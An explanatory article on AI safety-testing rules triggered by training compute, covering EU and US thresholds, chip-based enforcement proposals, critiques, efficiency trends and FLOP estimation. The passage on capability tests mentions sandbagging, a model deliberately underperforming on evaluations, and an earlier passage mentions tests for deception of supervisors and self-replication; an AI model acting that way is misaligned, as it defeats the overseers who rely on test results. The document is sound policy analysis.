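# Safety testing triggered by training compute, and its enforcement on hardware

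## What a compute-triggered testing rule is

A compute-triggered testing rule requires an AI developer to test a model for dangerous capabilities once its training has used more than a set amount of computation. The European Union has such a rule. The United States government had a milder one, mainly a duty to report, between October 2023 and January 2025. Researchers have proposed stricter versions, under which a developer would need a government's permission to train or release the largest models. Drug regulation similarly requires a company to test a medicine before selling it, but regulators can easily identify which products are drugs. Nobody can tell from the plans for an AI model whether it will be dangerous, so the rule uses the amount of computation, which people can work out in advance, as a stand-in.

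### Training runs, chips and operations

The models these rules cover consist of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in a fixed structure. To train a model, software passes data through it, measures the error in its predictions and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce that error. The software repeats these steps thousands or millions of times, and the whole process is called a training run.

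Developers split training into two stages. Pre-training is the main run, in which the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across a very large and varied collection of writing. Post-training follows, and consists of fine-tuning on smaller, chosen sets of examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and people or software score the results. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) estimated that fine-tuning usually takes about 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training, and 14 per cent in one of the largest cases they knew of. Partly for that reason, they recommended that regulators count only pre-training compute. That advice is now dated because, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), reinforcement learning has since become more important relative to pre-training, as has the computation a finished model uses while it works on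 an answer.

Running a trained model is called inference. Producing a single answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in training, but a popular model serves hundreds of millions of people, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that total inference compute can eventually exceed training compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveyed the existing threshold regimes and found that all of them base their duties on training compute and none on inference compute.

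Developers do all this on AI chips, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, which carry out huge numbers of multiplications at the same time. A leading model is far too large for one chip, so developers use fast network links to join thousands of chips into a cluster, where they constantly exchange partial results. Slow links make training take longer, as a 2023 article in the magazine Asterisk explains, so large runs have happened in large data centres. Much of the appeal of regulating computation is that a data centre full of expensive chips is easier to find and count than an algorithm or a dataset.

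The rules measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are individual arithmetic operations on numbers with a fractional part. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the speed of a chip or cluster. Heim and Koessler give the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would take about 53,000 chip-weeks, equivalent to running a thousand A100s for a year or ten thousand for a little over five weeks. These figures assume that the chips always run at full speed, which they don't in practice.

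The first American rule used both total operations and speed. It required reporting for any model trained with more than 10^26 operations and, separately, for any cluster in a single data centre with a capacity of 10^20 operations per second and fast enough internal links (Federal Register, 2023). At full capacity, a cluster of that speed would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or under twelve days. The government could therefore learn who was able to carry out a very large run from the cluster reports, and who had done so from the model reports.

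### What the tests look for, and when they come

A safety evaluation tests whether a model can do serious harm or tends to, and whether its safeguards hold. It may test whether the model could help a non-expert make a biological weapon, whether it would deceive the people supervising it, or whether its trained refusals survive a determined user. An early test from the organisation ARC Evals, nicknamed "Survive and Spread", tested whether a model could copy itself and acquire resources. The 2023 American order relied on red-teaming, a structured search for flaws in which the testers often play the attacker. Companies were to report results on biological weapons, software exploits, the use of software to influence events, and self-replication. A model with the relevant dangerous abilities fell within the order's scope even if the developer had shipped it with protections against misuse.

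When a safety test takes place matters as much as what it covers. Developers use new models inside the company, on their own code and research, before opening them to customers or posting their weights for download. This internal deployment can go on for some time and may never lead to a release. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) noted that internal use and small trials blur the boundary between developing a model and deploying it, that thieves may take a model before its release, and that a company might keep a model private and sell only what the model helps it invent. A rule that requires testing only before public release, which is what most people picture, misses all three cases.

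### Who has to do what

Put together, the rule is a chain of six steps, with different people responsible for each.

1. A legislature or agency sets the line. EU legislators wrote 10^25 FLOP into the AI Act, and the Commission can amend the figure, as the European Commission's *Article 51* page sets out.
2. The developer forecasts its compute. It has to reserve chips long before a big run starts, so it can know before training ends whether it will cross the line. Recital 112 of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, rests on exactly this reasoning.
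3. The developer notifies an authority. The EU deadline, on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, is two weeks after the model meets the threshold or after it becomes known that it will. The developer can use the same notice to argue that its model does not deserve the classification.
4. Somebody tests the model. This may be the developer's own staff, an outside firm or a government institute.
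5. Somebody decides, on the strength of the results, whether the developer may train the model further, use it internally or release it.
6. Somebody checks that no developer has hidden a run.

The rule starts with training compute because Anderljung and colleagues wanted a definition that a regulator could apply to a planned model, and a model's abilities can be observed only after it is built. For the same reason, Heim and Koessler treat the threshold only as a first filter for identifying models that deserve a close look. They argue that evaluations should generally determine which safeguards a developer must adopt.

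The proposals differ most on step five. Anderljung and colleagues describe a range of outcomes, from release without restriction, through release with added safeguards, to no release. They leave open whether the company makes that choice under a regulator's supervision or needs a government licence. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, goes further and sketches a "release gate", at which a regulator would review independent test results and either authorise the model or send the developer back for more tests, safeguards or post-training. Belfield would also require the developer to submit a structured argument, before a very large run began, that the run was acceptably safe, much as the operator of a nuclear plant does. In time, the regulator might have to approve the run itself.

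The sixth step is the least developed in practice. Belfield proposes that the largest data centres send auditors regular anonymised usage reports, with inspections added later. No government has set up such a system. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compares the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom and finds that all three rely on developers' self-reported figures, with no independent technical way to check them. This is a serious gap because steps three to five all start from the developer's own calculations, so a company that undercounts or doesn't report its compute can avoid the test.

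### Where the idea came from

The parts of this chain appeared within about a year of one another. In March 2023, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) addressed the last part, detecting developers who cheat. It proposed that a chip's built-in software occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in its memory. Inspectors would check the snapshots from a random sample of chips against the developer's records of its training runs, and governments would track new chips through the supply chain so that nobody could secretly stockpile them. The scheme could help enforce a reporting duty, an approval requirement or a ban.

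The white paper by Anderljung and colleagues followed in July, with 24 contributors from universities, think tanks and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It popularized the term "frontier AI" for highly capable general models that could pose severe risks to public safety. The contributors suggested using a very large amount of training compute as an initial way to identify these models. They said their definition was too loose to put into law, and they thought licensing might well be excessive for the models of the time.

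Governments still adopted compute thresholds quickly. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, setting a provisional threshold of 10^26 operations until the Secretary of Commerce chose a better one. The EU's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, set a threshold ten times lower and imposed firmer duties. It requires developers of models above the threshold to carry out evaluations, while the American order mostly required companies to report on them. President Trump rescinded that order on 20 January 2025. Its successor, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, selects models by their hacking ability instead of their training compute and invites companies to a voluntary 30-day government review, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

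*Secure, Governable Chips*, published in January 2024 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed that chips themselves could enforce the rule. It came out between the American order and the European law, and it describes two functions. The first, verification, would let a chip's owner prove a claim about its use, such as how much computation a training run consumed, without handing over the data or the code. The second is an operating licence, a digital key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically and without which the chip stops working. Shavit's chips, by contrast, would only have kept records. CNAS named reporting training runs above the 2023 order's threshold as one possible use. It estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to make the security strong enough, because most commercial chips lack protection against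 a well-funded owner who can take the hardware apart.

### Triggers, caps and export controls

Public argument often runs together three kinds of rule that all involve computation or chips.

A testing trigger allows training above a compute threshold but attaches duties to it, whereas a cap forbids it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the thresholds in several proposed international agreements. Some contain both a trigger and a cap. Aguirre's proposal, for example, would regulate training from 10^25 FLOP and prohibit it above 10^27. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's trigger, so their agreement would ban runs that EU law only requires to be evaluated. A permit system falls between a trigger and a cap. The Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, proposed in the US in 2024, would have required developers of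 higher-compute models to get a permit before training or deploying them.

The difference between a testing rule and a cap on training compute matters for enforcement as well as politics. If a developer breaks a testing rule, an authority that finds out a month later can still order the test, though the model may have done harm or leaked by then. Under a cap, the finished model is itself the violation, and its owner can copy the weights without anyone noticing. Enforcing a cap therefore requires earlier detection and a reliable way to stop a run in progress.

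An export control restricts who may buy a chip. The American restrictions of October 2022 and October 2023 on sales to China apply to chips above certain levels of performance, whatever the buyer intends to train. A developer in California can break a testing rule with legally bought chips, and a smuggled chip may never be used in a training run large enough to trigger testing. Shavit saw the bluntness of export controls as a reason to develop a more targeted approach, since the same hardware trains both useful and harmful models and a ban on sales stops both.

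Export controls and training rules are easy to confuse because the same security features could enforce either. CNAS expected its mechanisms to be used first for export enforcement, with training rules as a later use. Legislation has also started with exports. The Chip Security Act, which American legislators were still negotiating as part of the annual defence bill in November 2026, would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify whether anyone has diverted them to a forbidden destination. The requirement does not concern how much training a chip has done. Periodic visits to the buyer's site could satisfy it, according to the committee text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026).

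No jurisdiction yet uses hardware to enforce a training-compute threshold. Nvidia's H100 chip has counters that track operations, but Ansari notes that they were designed for debugging and that software can access them, which makes them poor evidence if the chip's owner wants to cheat. Ansari says tamper-resistant metering on the chip still needs research and development and has no working prototype.

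## How well training compute picks out dangerous models

Measuring training compute more accurately is worthwhile only if compute is related to danger. Heim and Koessler connect the two through a chain of correlations. More training compute lowers a model's loss, which is its average error when it predicts text. Lower loss tends to come with more skill at practical tasks. More skill tends to come with more risk, because a capable model is more useful to criminals and more people come to depend on it. Researchers have measured the link between compute and loss many times and describe it with formulas called scaling laws. The other links are looser. Some skills appear suddenly as loss falls, and larger models have done worse than smaller ones at a few tasks. The harm from a given skill also depends on who wants to misuse it and how good society's defences are. Heim and Koessler call compute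 a "very crude proxy" for risk but still want regulators to use it.

### Why a crude filter might be good enough

Proponents of compute thresholds give mostly practical reasons. A developer can calculate the compute of a planned run from the model's design and the amount of data. A cloud company can confirm how much computation a customer used without seeing the customer's code or data. Using less compute to stay under a threshold also produces a weaker model if the methods stay the same, whereas a developer could make a model do badly on a particular test with little loss of real ability.

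Training compute also indicates how much a model cost to train. Heim and Koessler assume that an Nvidia H100 chip rents for $1.80 an hour, which they call optimistic. At that price, the main training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and $70 million at 10^26. Few startups or university groups spend that much on one run, so most fall below the threshold without needing a special exemption.

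Whether all this makes up for the crudeness depends on what happens to a model above the line. Suppose p is the chance that a model is dangerous, H the harm it would do, r the share of that harm a test would prevent, and c the cost of the test. Testing is worthwhile when

p × r × H > c

Nobody has good figures for H, so the formula can't be used to set a threshold. But it helps explain why a filter for deciding which models to test can be much cruder than one for deciding which to ban. If the possible harm is very large and a test is fairly cheap, even a small p justifies testing, so the filter only has to separate models with a small chance of being dangerous from models with almost none. Heim and Koessler give a related rule that stricter requirements should have a higher threshold. In the formula, a larger c requires a larger p.

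Other regulators already use thresholds to decide when a risk assessment is needed. The US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant has passed a set concentration before it starts a full ecological risk assessment. The EU's Digital Services Act requires risk assessments from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

A compute threshold can flag a harmless model or miss a dangerous one. If it flags a harmless model, the developer pays for evaluations and loses some time, and the regulator's staff spend hours reading the results, but the test reveals the mistake. A dangerous model that the threshold misses goes untested, so nothing later in the process corrects the error. Objections about missed models are therefore more serious than objections about needless tests.

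Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written after California's governor questioned such thresholds in 2024, points out that regulators who dropped compute thresholds would have to test every new model. That would mean thousands of evaluations of models that foreseeably pose no risk, at a cost only the largest companies could afford. The article also argues that a new dangerous skill will probably appear first in one of the largest training runs, because the most capable language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. It doesn't address what regulators should do when smaller models later gain the same skill, which is where most of the problems with compute thresholds arise.

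### Hooker's objections

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, made the best-known attack on compute thresholds in July 2024. Ansari quotes her verdict that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy primer that draws on her essay, breaks the argument into two parts: compute doesn't determine capability, and capability doesn't determine risk. (Cohere sells language models, so it has a commercial interest in where regulators draw the line.)

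According to the primer, developers can make a model more capable without much extra computation by removing duplicates and weak material from the training data, fine-tuning the model on instructions, letting it use tools, or changing its architecture. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a system that recognised cats in images. A paper published a year later described doing the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips. Among language models, the primer notes that Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters outperforms Falcon with 180 billion.

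The Llama comparison is weaker evidence than it seems. It counts parameters, but a small model trained on far more text can still use a lot of compute. It also compares a newer model with an older one, so much of the difference may come from better methods. Heim and Koessler reply that such progress isn't evasion, because a developer at a given time can't simply choose to use less compute and keep the same ability. That is true, but it helps a regulator very little, because a dangerous model below the compute threshold goes untested whether it got there through better methods or through cheating by its developer.

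Cohere argues that harm depends on the training data, the setting in which people use the model and the safety work done on it. The primer also warns that thresholds could draw attention away from present harms, since existing models were unlikely to reach them. In mid-2024 that was true of the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP but not of the European threshold of 10^25. Heim and Koessler list Inflection-2 as officially reported above the European threshold, and GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra as estimated to be above it. They also agree that most AI rules, including those on discrimination, copyright and privacy, shouldn't depend on compute. The remaining disagreement is about whether the threshold will keep covering the models that could cause a catastrophe.

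California's governor, Gavin Newsom, commissioned a review of frontier AI policy in September 2024, the month he vetoed a state bill on frontier models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) takes a position between the two camps. It advises against using training compute alone, but suggests that if lawmakers use it at all, it may work best as an inexpensive initial screen, which is what Heim and Koessler recommend. The report lists more defects in the measure than they do, including rapid gains in efficiency, the shift of computation from training to inference, and the difficulty of accounting for distillation and synthetic data.

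### How fast a fixed line goes out of date

Algorithmic efficiency is the performance a developer gets from each operation. As it improves, developers need less compute to reach a given level of ability, so models trained at a fixed compute threshold become more capable.

The most widely used estimate of how fast language models' compute needs fall comes from Ho and colleagues, who studied 231 models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that they found the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months (95 per cent confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), a fall by a factor of about 2.7 a year. The EU adopted its threshold of 10^25 FLOP in June 2024, thirty months ago. If the trend has held since, a model that needed 10^25 FLOP then would need about 8 × 10^23 now. The confidence interval gives a range of about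 10^23 to 2 × 10^24, so the model would be well below the threshold even at the slowest rate in the interval.

More recent measurements don't settle the rate, and some are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looks for models that match an earlier model's ability with less training compute. The reductions range from 2 to 400 times, with a median of around 10 times a year, but the data are sparse and the paper calls the method "quite unreliable". Gundlach and colleagues (2025) studied the price of running open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, they found that the price of achieving a fixed score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell by a factor of 3.2 a year, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.5 to 6.8. Because this estimate covers inference rather than training, it supports the general picture of rising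 efficiency more than any particular rate.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that algorithmic progress has not come at a steady rate. It attributes 72 per cent of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale and at 2023 levels of compute, to the switch from LSTMs, which process text one word after another, to the transformers in use today. It attributes most of the rest to a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. The gains were much smaller for small models. At 10^16 FLOP, efficiency may have improved only about 20-fold over the decade, compared with roughly 3,400-fold at the larger scale. Ho and colleagues' estimate was 22,000-fold.

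This finding is partly reassuring for a regulator, because someone with few chips may progress more slowly than average. But if progress comes in a few large steps, a threshold could remain useful for years and then become much less useful within months. That makes it harder to rely on Heim and Koessler's expectation that the relationship between compute and risk would shift gradually.

Efficiency gains also reduce the number of chips that inspectors have to find. In a worked example from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), efficiency improves about threefold a year, so a job that needs 10,000 H100 chips in 2022 needs about 1,000 in 2024. Much of this progress comes from ordinary research and engineering, and the paper warns that AI systems able to do that research could speed up progress further.

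### Reinforcement learning, inference and distillation

Other techniques add ability after the main training run, and a count of pre-training compute doesn't include these gains. Heim and Koessler, citing work from 2023, put the benefit of post-training at the equivalent of 5 to 20 times more training compute. Every serious developer does some post-training, so a regulator can partly allow for it by basing the compute threshold on the abilities of finished products. Heim and Koessler also suggest a safety margin of about a factor of ten for future improvements. They doubt that post-training would let a model skip whole generations.

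That was in 2024, before reinforcement learning and inference became as important as they are now. *Frontier AI Auditing* now uses pre-training compute as its example of how a proxy can go wrong. Reinforcement learning is easier to deal with than inference, because when it uses a lot of compute, a rule can include that compute in the total. But when it adds a lot of capability for very little compute, it gradually makes the threshold less effective, as other efficiency gains do.

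Inference is harder to account for, because the extra computation comes after the developer has finished. A model can reason at greater length, or make many attempts and keep the best. If it solves a task on 5 per cent of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99 per cent. Repeated attempts help only if somebody can recognise the successful one, which is easy for a task such as breaking into a computer and much harder for one that requires a laboratory. Users can also turn a modest model into a capable agent by building software that gives it tools and memory.

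*Beyond Training* gives the example of an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers once, but only 10^24 if it uses more inference. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but no training threshold can solve the problem they illustrate, because whoever runs the model decides how much inference to use. *Beyond Training* concludes that training compute remains useful for picking out models early but can't be used to govern what happens to them afterwards.

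Distillation trains a small model on the output of a larger one, which gives it some of the larger model's skill without repeating that model's training. Because fine-tuning takes so little compute, the small model can stay far below a compute threshold that the larger one crossed. Cohere cites Aya 23 as a model that benefited from this kind of synthetic data, and notes that its version with 8 billion parameters outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion. It is unclear how much of that improvement came from distillation, since the two models differ in many other ways.

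A distilled model learns from a teacher model, and if the teacher was trained with more compute than the threshold, someone should already have tested it. Regulators would then know which skills to look for in smaller models, but they would still need a way to find those models that doesn't rely on training compute.

### Narrow biological models

The techniques above all start from a general model, but a system trained only on biological data may never come near a general threshold, even if it is dangerous. Heim and Koessler report that specialised biological tools, such as programs that predict the shapes of proteins, generally need about a hundred times less compute than general models. The 2023 US executive order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. By one estimate, only one model had reached it by mid-2024.

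Lowering the threshold for biological tools doesn't make compute a good measure of their danger. The argument for a compute threshold rests on scaling laws, which researchers haven't established well for these tools. Data quality seems to matter much more than compute. A threshold low enough to catch these tools would also cover many academic groups and small companies. Heim and Koessler are uncertain whether a compute threshold makes sense for them. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests separate triggers for particular dangers, so that a model that scores poorly on general tests could still be examined.

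### How many models will cross the line

A threshold meant for a handful of companies may come to cover more. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects the total compute that developers will use for training and divides it among runs of different sizes, based on the pattern of earlier years. The table gives the results for the end of 2028.

| Threshold | Median number of models above it | 90 per cent interval |
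|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 81 | 45 to 148 |

The number of new models above each threshold also grows from year to year. This would strain a regulator that had to read every evaluation, and the paper warns of excessive burdens on developers too. The forecast dates from April 2025 and extrapolates from past compute allocations, so it would be inaccurate if developers shifted a large share of their compute to inference or to fewer, larger training runs.

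The threshold could instead move with the largest training run to date. If it covered every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as that run, the median forecast is a fairly steady 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, which a regulator could plan its staffing around.

But this steadiness reduces safety. Heim and Koessler report that training compute has grown about four times a year, and a line set at a tenth of the largest run would rise at the same pace. At Ho and colleagues' rate, the compute needed for a given ability falls about 2.7 times a year. Relative to the line, that compute would therefore shrink by a factor of almost eleven each year. A model with a dangerous skill that only the largest model has today could fall below the line in about a year. A relative line also requires the regulator to know the size of the largest run, and a developer planning a project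 couldn't be sure where the line would be when the project finished.

### Who could move it, and in which direction

The first two governments to adopt thresholds chose fixed numbers and let officials change them. The 2023 American order gave the job to the Secretary of Commerce, in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. In the EU, the Commission can amend the figure through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) approves of this because it is quicker than getting a new law through the full Parliament, but notes that a quick procedure doesn't help a panel of experts choose the number. Heim and Koessler think officials should review the figure at least every couple of months.

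Heim and Koessler find good arguments for both raising and lowering the compute threshold. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, since a given level of danger now takes less compute. But they also let more developers reach that level, so a lower threshold would cover startups and academics and multiply the regulator's work. Cheaper chips also increase the number of developers who can reach the threshold, but they don't make a training run of a given size more dangerous. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. If that continues, the $7 million run of 2024 will cost about $1.6 million at the end of 2028. Heim and Koessler suspect that the EU's legislators confused the effects of better algorithms and cheaper chips when they told the Commission to take account of "increased hardware efficiency" in setting the threshold.

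If tests show that all models just above the threshold are harmless, the regulator can raise it. Belfield describes the 10^26 FLOP threshold as intended to rise over time so that it affects only a few systems. A rising threshold suits a rule meant to notice new dangers when they first appear. But to keep a known danger under supervision, the threshold has to fall as models that pose it take less compute to train. A government that wants to do both will eventually need a second trigger.

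European law also lets the Commission classify a model by criteria other than training compute, such as its data, abilities or users, and a scientific panel can alert the Commission to models that the compute threshold misses. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that any law allow officials to replace the metric as well as the threshold.

### Other triggers

Bommasani and colleagues sort the possible triggers into properties of the developer, the cost of the model, properties of the model, and its effect on the world. They advise lawmakers to start from the purpose of the rule. If the purpose is to spare small firms, for instance, it makes sense to look at firm size. They then ask when anyone can know a trigger's value, how hard it is to measure, and whether an outsider can check it. The lack of an outside check caused trouble under an earlier AI law in New York, where companies decided for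 themselves whether the law applied to them and compliance was very low.

Heim and Koessler give rough ratings to eleven metrics. The table shows those most relevant to a testing rule.

| Trigger | Correlation with risk | Known before training | Ease of outside checking | Difficulty of evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | Yes | High | High |
| Loss | Medium to high | No | Medium | High |
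| Capability tests | Medium to high | No | Medium | Low to medium |
| Effective compute | Medium to high | No | Medium | Medium |
| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | No | Medium | High |
| Risk estimates | High | Yes | Medium | Medium |

These ratings are judgements, not measurements, and rating training compute as hard to evade looks generous after two years of progress in distillation and inference. They still show a general trade-off, with measures that track risk more closely tending to become available later or take more work.

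**Capability tests** are the obvious alternative to compute thresholds, and the American order of June 2026 relies on a classified benchmark of hacking skill. A capability test can catch an efficient small model that a compute threshold would miss. But someone has to test a model to learn whether it needs further safety testing, and by then the developer has already built it. A test that finds no dangerous skill also doesn't prove that the model lacks one. Companies can pick favourable tests, and a model may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* rejects evaluations as the primary threshold because no set of tests covers every potential risk. A very cheap preliminary test might avoid some of the expense of full testing, though it would be easier to game.

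*Frontier AI Auditing* defines frontier AI in relative terms, as general-purpose systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. This definition doesn't depend on how developers achieved that performance, and the number of systems it covers would change with the pace of progress.

**Effective compute** adjusts the compute count for better algorithms. If a developer's methods are twelve times as efficient as those behind a reference model, a run of 10^24 FLOP counts as 1.2 × 10^25. Companies can use this internally to decide when to test a model in development. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using it for now, because there is no agreed performance measure for the comparison and the calculation could expose trade secrets.

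**Spending and revenue** are easier for non-specialists to understand. SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed, used a training cost of $100 million. A fixed sum buys more compute as chips improve, so the threshold measured in FLOP would rise by about 40 per cent a year if chips improve at the rate Heim and Koessler cite. Bommasani and colleagues warn that monetary costs are difficult to compare between developers. They are more sceptical of general measures of company size, since influential AI developers can be small, as the Chinese company DeepSeek showed, and a huge firm in another industry may only be experimenting with AI. Revenue is a poor guide to which models need testing, though it is a reasonable guide to which developers can afford it.

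**The number of users** works best for harms that grow as more people depend on a model. It comes too late if a model is stolen before release or used only inside a company. Developers of open-weight models may not know how many people use their models.

Lawmakers can also combine triggers. Covering only models that use a lot of compute *and* cost a lot to train spares more developers, while covering models that use a lot of compute *or* match the abilities of those that do catches more of the dangerous ones. Versions of SB 1047 mixed all three elements, and Transformer calls the capability clause "a bit of a fudge" while defending it. For a duty that goes no further than testing, "or" seems the better choice, because a test can clear a harmless model but the rule can't correct for a dangerous one it misses. It is hard to find the small models that match the large ones without testing all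 of them. Tips from outside researchers and cheap public benchmarks would help, but neither is reliable.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

The newest candidate, perplexity, came from inside the industry. On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that the leading developers agree not to cross shared limits until they can better understand and monitor their models. The limits could rest partly on perplexity, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026). Eight days later OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for agreed limits with safeguards before each step up, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. These are proposals for caps, but a regulator could also use perplexity to trigger a test.

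Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Its logarithm, log-perplexity, is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next, so a lower figure means better prediction. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) gives OpenAI's figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for more recent models. According to Pachocki, transformative skill in mathematics and cybersecurity emerges in that last range. If these are natural logarithms, 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37 per cent for the correct continuation, and 0.8 to 45 per cent. Small differences in log-perplexity evidently accompany large differences in ability, so a limit based on it would need very careful measurement.

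Log-perplexity is a form of the loss in Heim and Koessler's table, so the proposal uses a measure one step closer to capability than compute is. This accounts for better pre-training algorithms, because models with the same score would be treated the same however efficiently they were trained. However, nobody can measure the score until training is under way, although developers can forecast it using scaling laws. Everyone would also have to test on the same unseen text, and a model that had trained on some of it would get a misleading score.

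A perplexity limit would also do little to restrain reinforcement learning. A developer whose model had reached the limit could still train it to write code or find software flaws, and the model's perplexity might hardly change.

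## Counting the compute that went into a model

A developer has to estimate a model's training compute, either from the size of the model and the amount of data or from the number of chips and the time they ran. The arithmetic takes a few lines. Deciding which computation to count is harder, because developers now build models partly from generated text and older models, then train them further in repeated rounds.

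### Estimating from the model

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the software multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the product to a running sum. A forward pass through the model therefore takes about two operations per parameter. In training, a backward pass follows, in which the software works out how to correct the error. For each parameter it calculates how the error would change if the parameter changed, and also how much of the error to pass back to the layer before. Each calculation takes another multiplication and another addition, so the backward pass costs four operations per parameter. Together the two passes cost six:

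training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends this formula for most cases. If a developer freezes some parameters during a stage of training, each of those parameters requires four operations instead of six, because the software doesn't calculate how to change them.

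Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, which means that every parameter works on every token. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is almost four times the EU's threshold. The formula leaves out most of the compute used by attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the others. This compute grows with the length of the text. Erben and colleagues report that a detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6 per cent more. Most of Llama's training texts were about 8,000 tokens long, and only about 5 per cent of the training used texts of 131,000 tokens. A developer that trained mainly on very long texts would need the detailed calculation.

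The Commission also accepts the short formula for dense models that are large compared with their input, but its definition of "large" seems to contain a slip. It compares the number of parameters with a twelfth of the number of tokens in the input. A model with a billion parameters would pass that test even with an input of a billion tokens, so the test does not rule out long texts.

Many recent models are sparse. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The other experts perform no operations on that token, so the formula should include only the active parameters. Kimi K2, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has about a trillion parameters but uses 32 billion for each token. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens:

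6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (1.55 × 10^13) ≈ 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP

The model's training compute is less than a third of the EU's threshold and about a thirteenth of Llama's, although the two models were trained on nearly the same amount of text. Using all trillion parameters in the formula would give 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the threshold. A regulator who knows only a model's total size therefore can't tell whether its training compute exceeds the threshold.

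Outsiders can't do this calculation for most leading models. Erben and colleagues noted in 2025 that DeepSeek was the only maker of reasoning models that had published detailed information about its training methods or how it divided its compute.

### Estimating from the hardware

A developer can also work from its chips:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s per chip × share of peak achieved

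The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply this to an unnamed language model that took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. An H100 has a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s in the usual 16-bit format, and the Commission assumes that the chips achieved half of it:

370,000 × 3,600 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.5 ≈ 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP

The share of peak is the least certain of these inputs. A chip in constant use can still do far less arithmetic than its rated peak, because it spends time moving data through memory or waiting for results it needs. Erben and colleagues give a typical range of 20 to 60 per cent for language models.

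Meta used 16,384 H100s to train Llama 3.1 405B. At 40 per cent of peak throughput, that cluster performs about 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s and would need 68 days to reach 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. At 20 per cent it would need 136 days, and at 60 per cent 45 days. If someone knew the chips and the dates but had to guess the share of peak, their estimate of the training compute could be wrong by a factor of three.

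The peak depends on the number format, because halving the bits used to store each number roughly doubles the operations per second. The Commission tells developers to count every operation equally, whatever its precision. That is reasonable for a measure meant to track capability, since Erben and colleagues report that, for the same number of operations, a model trained in 32-bit arithmetic is only marginally better than one trained in 16-bit. But the developer has to use the peak for the format it trained in. If it trained in 8-bit arithmetic but used the 16-bit peak, it would report about half the true total. When jobs in different formats share a chip, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak for the smallest format, which may overstate the total.

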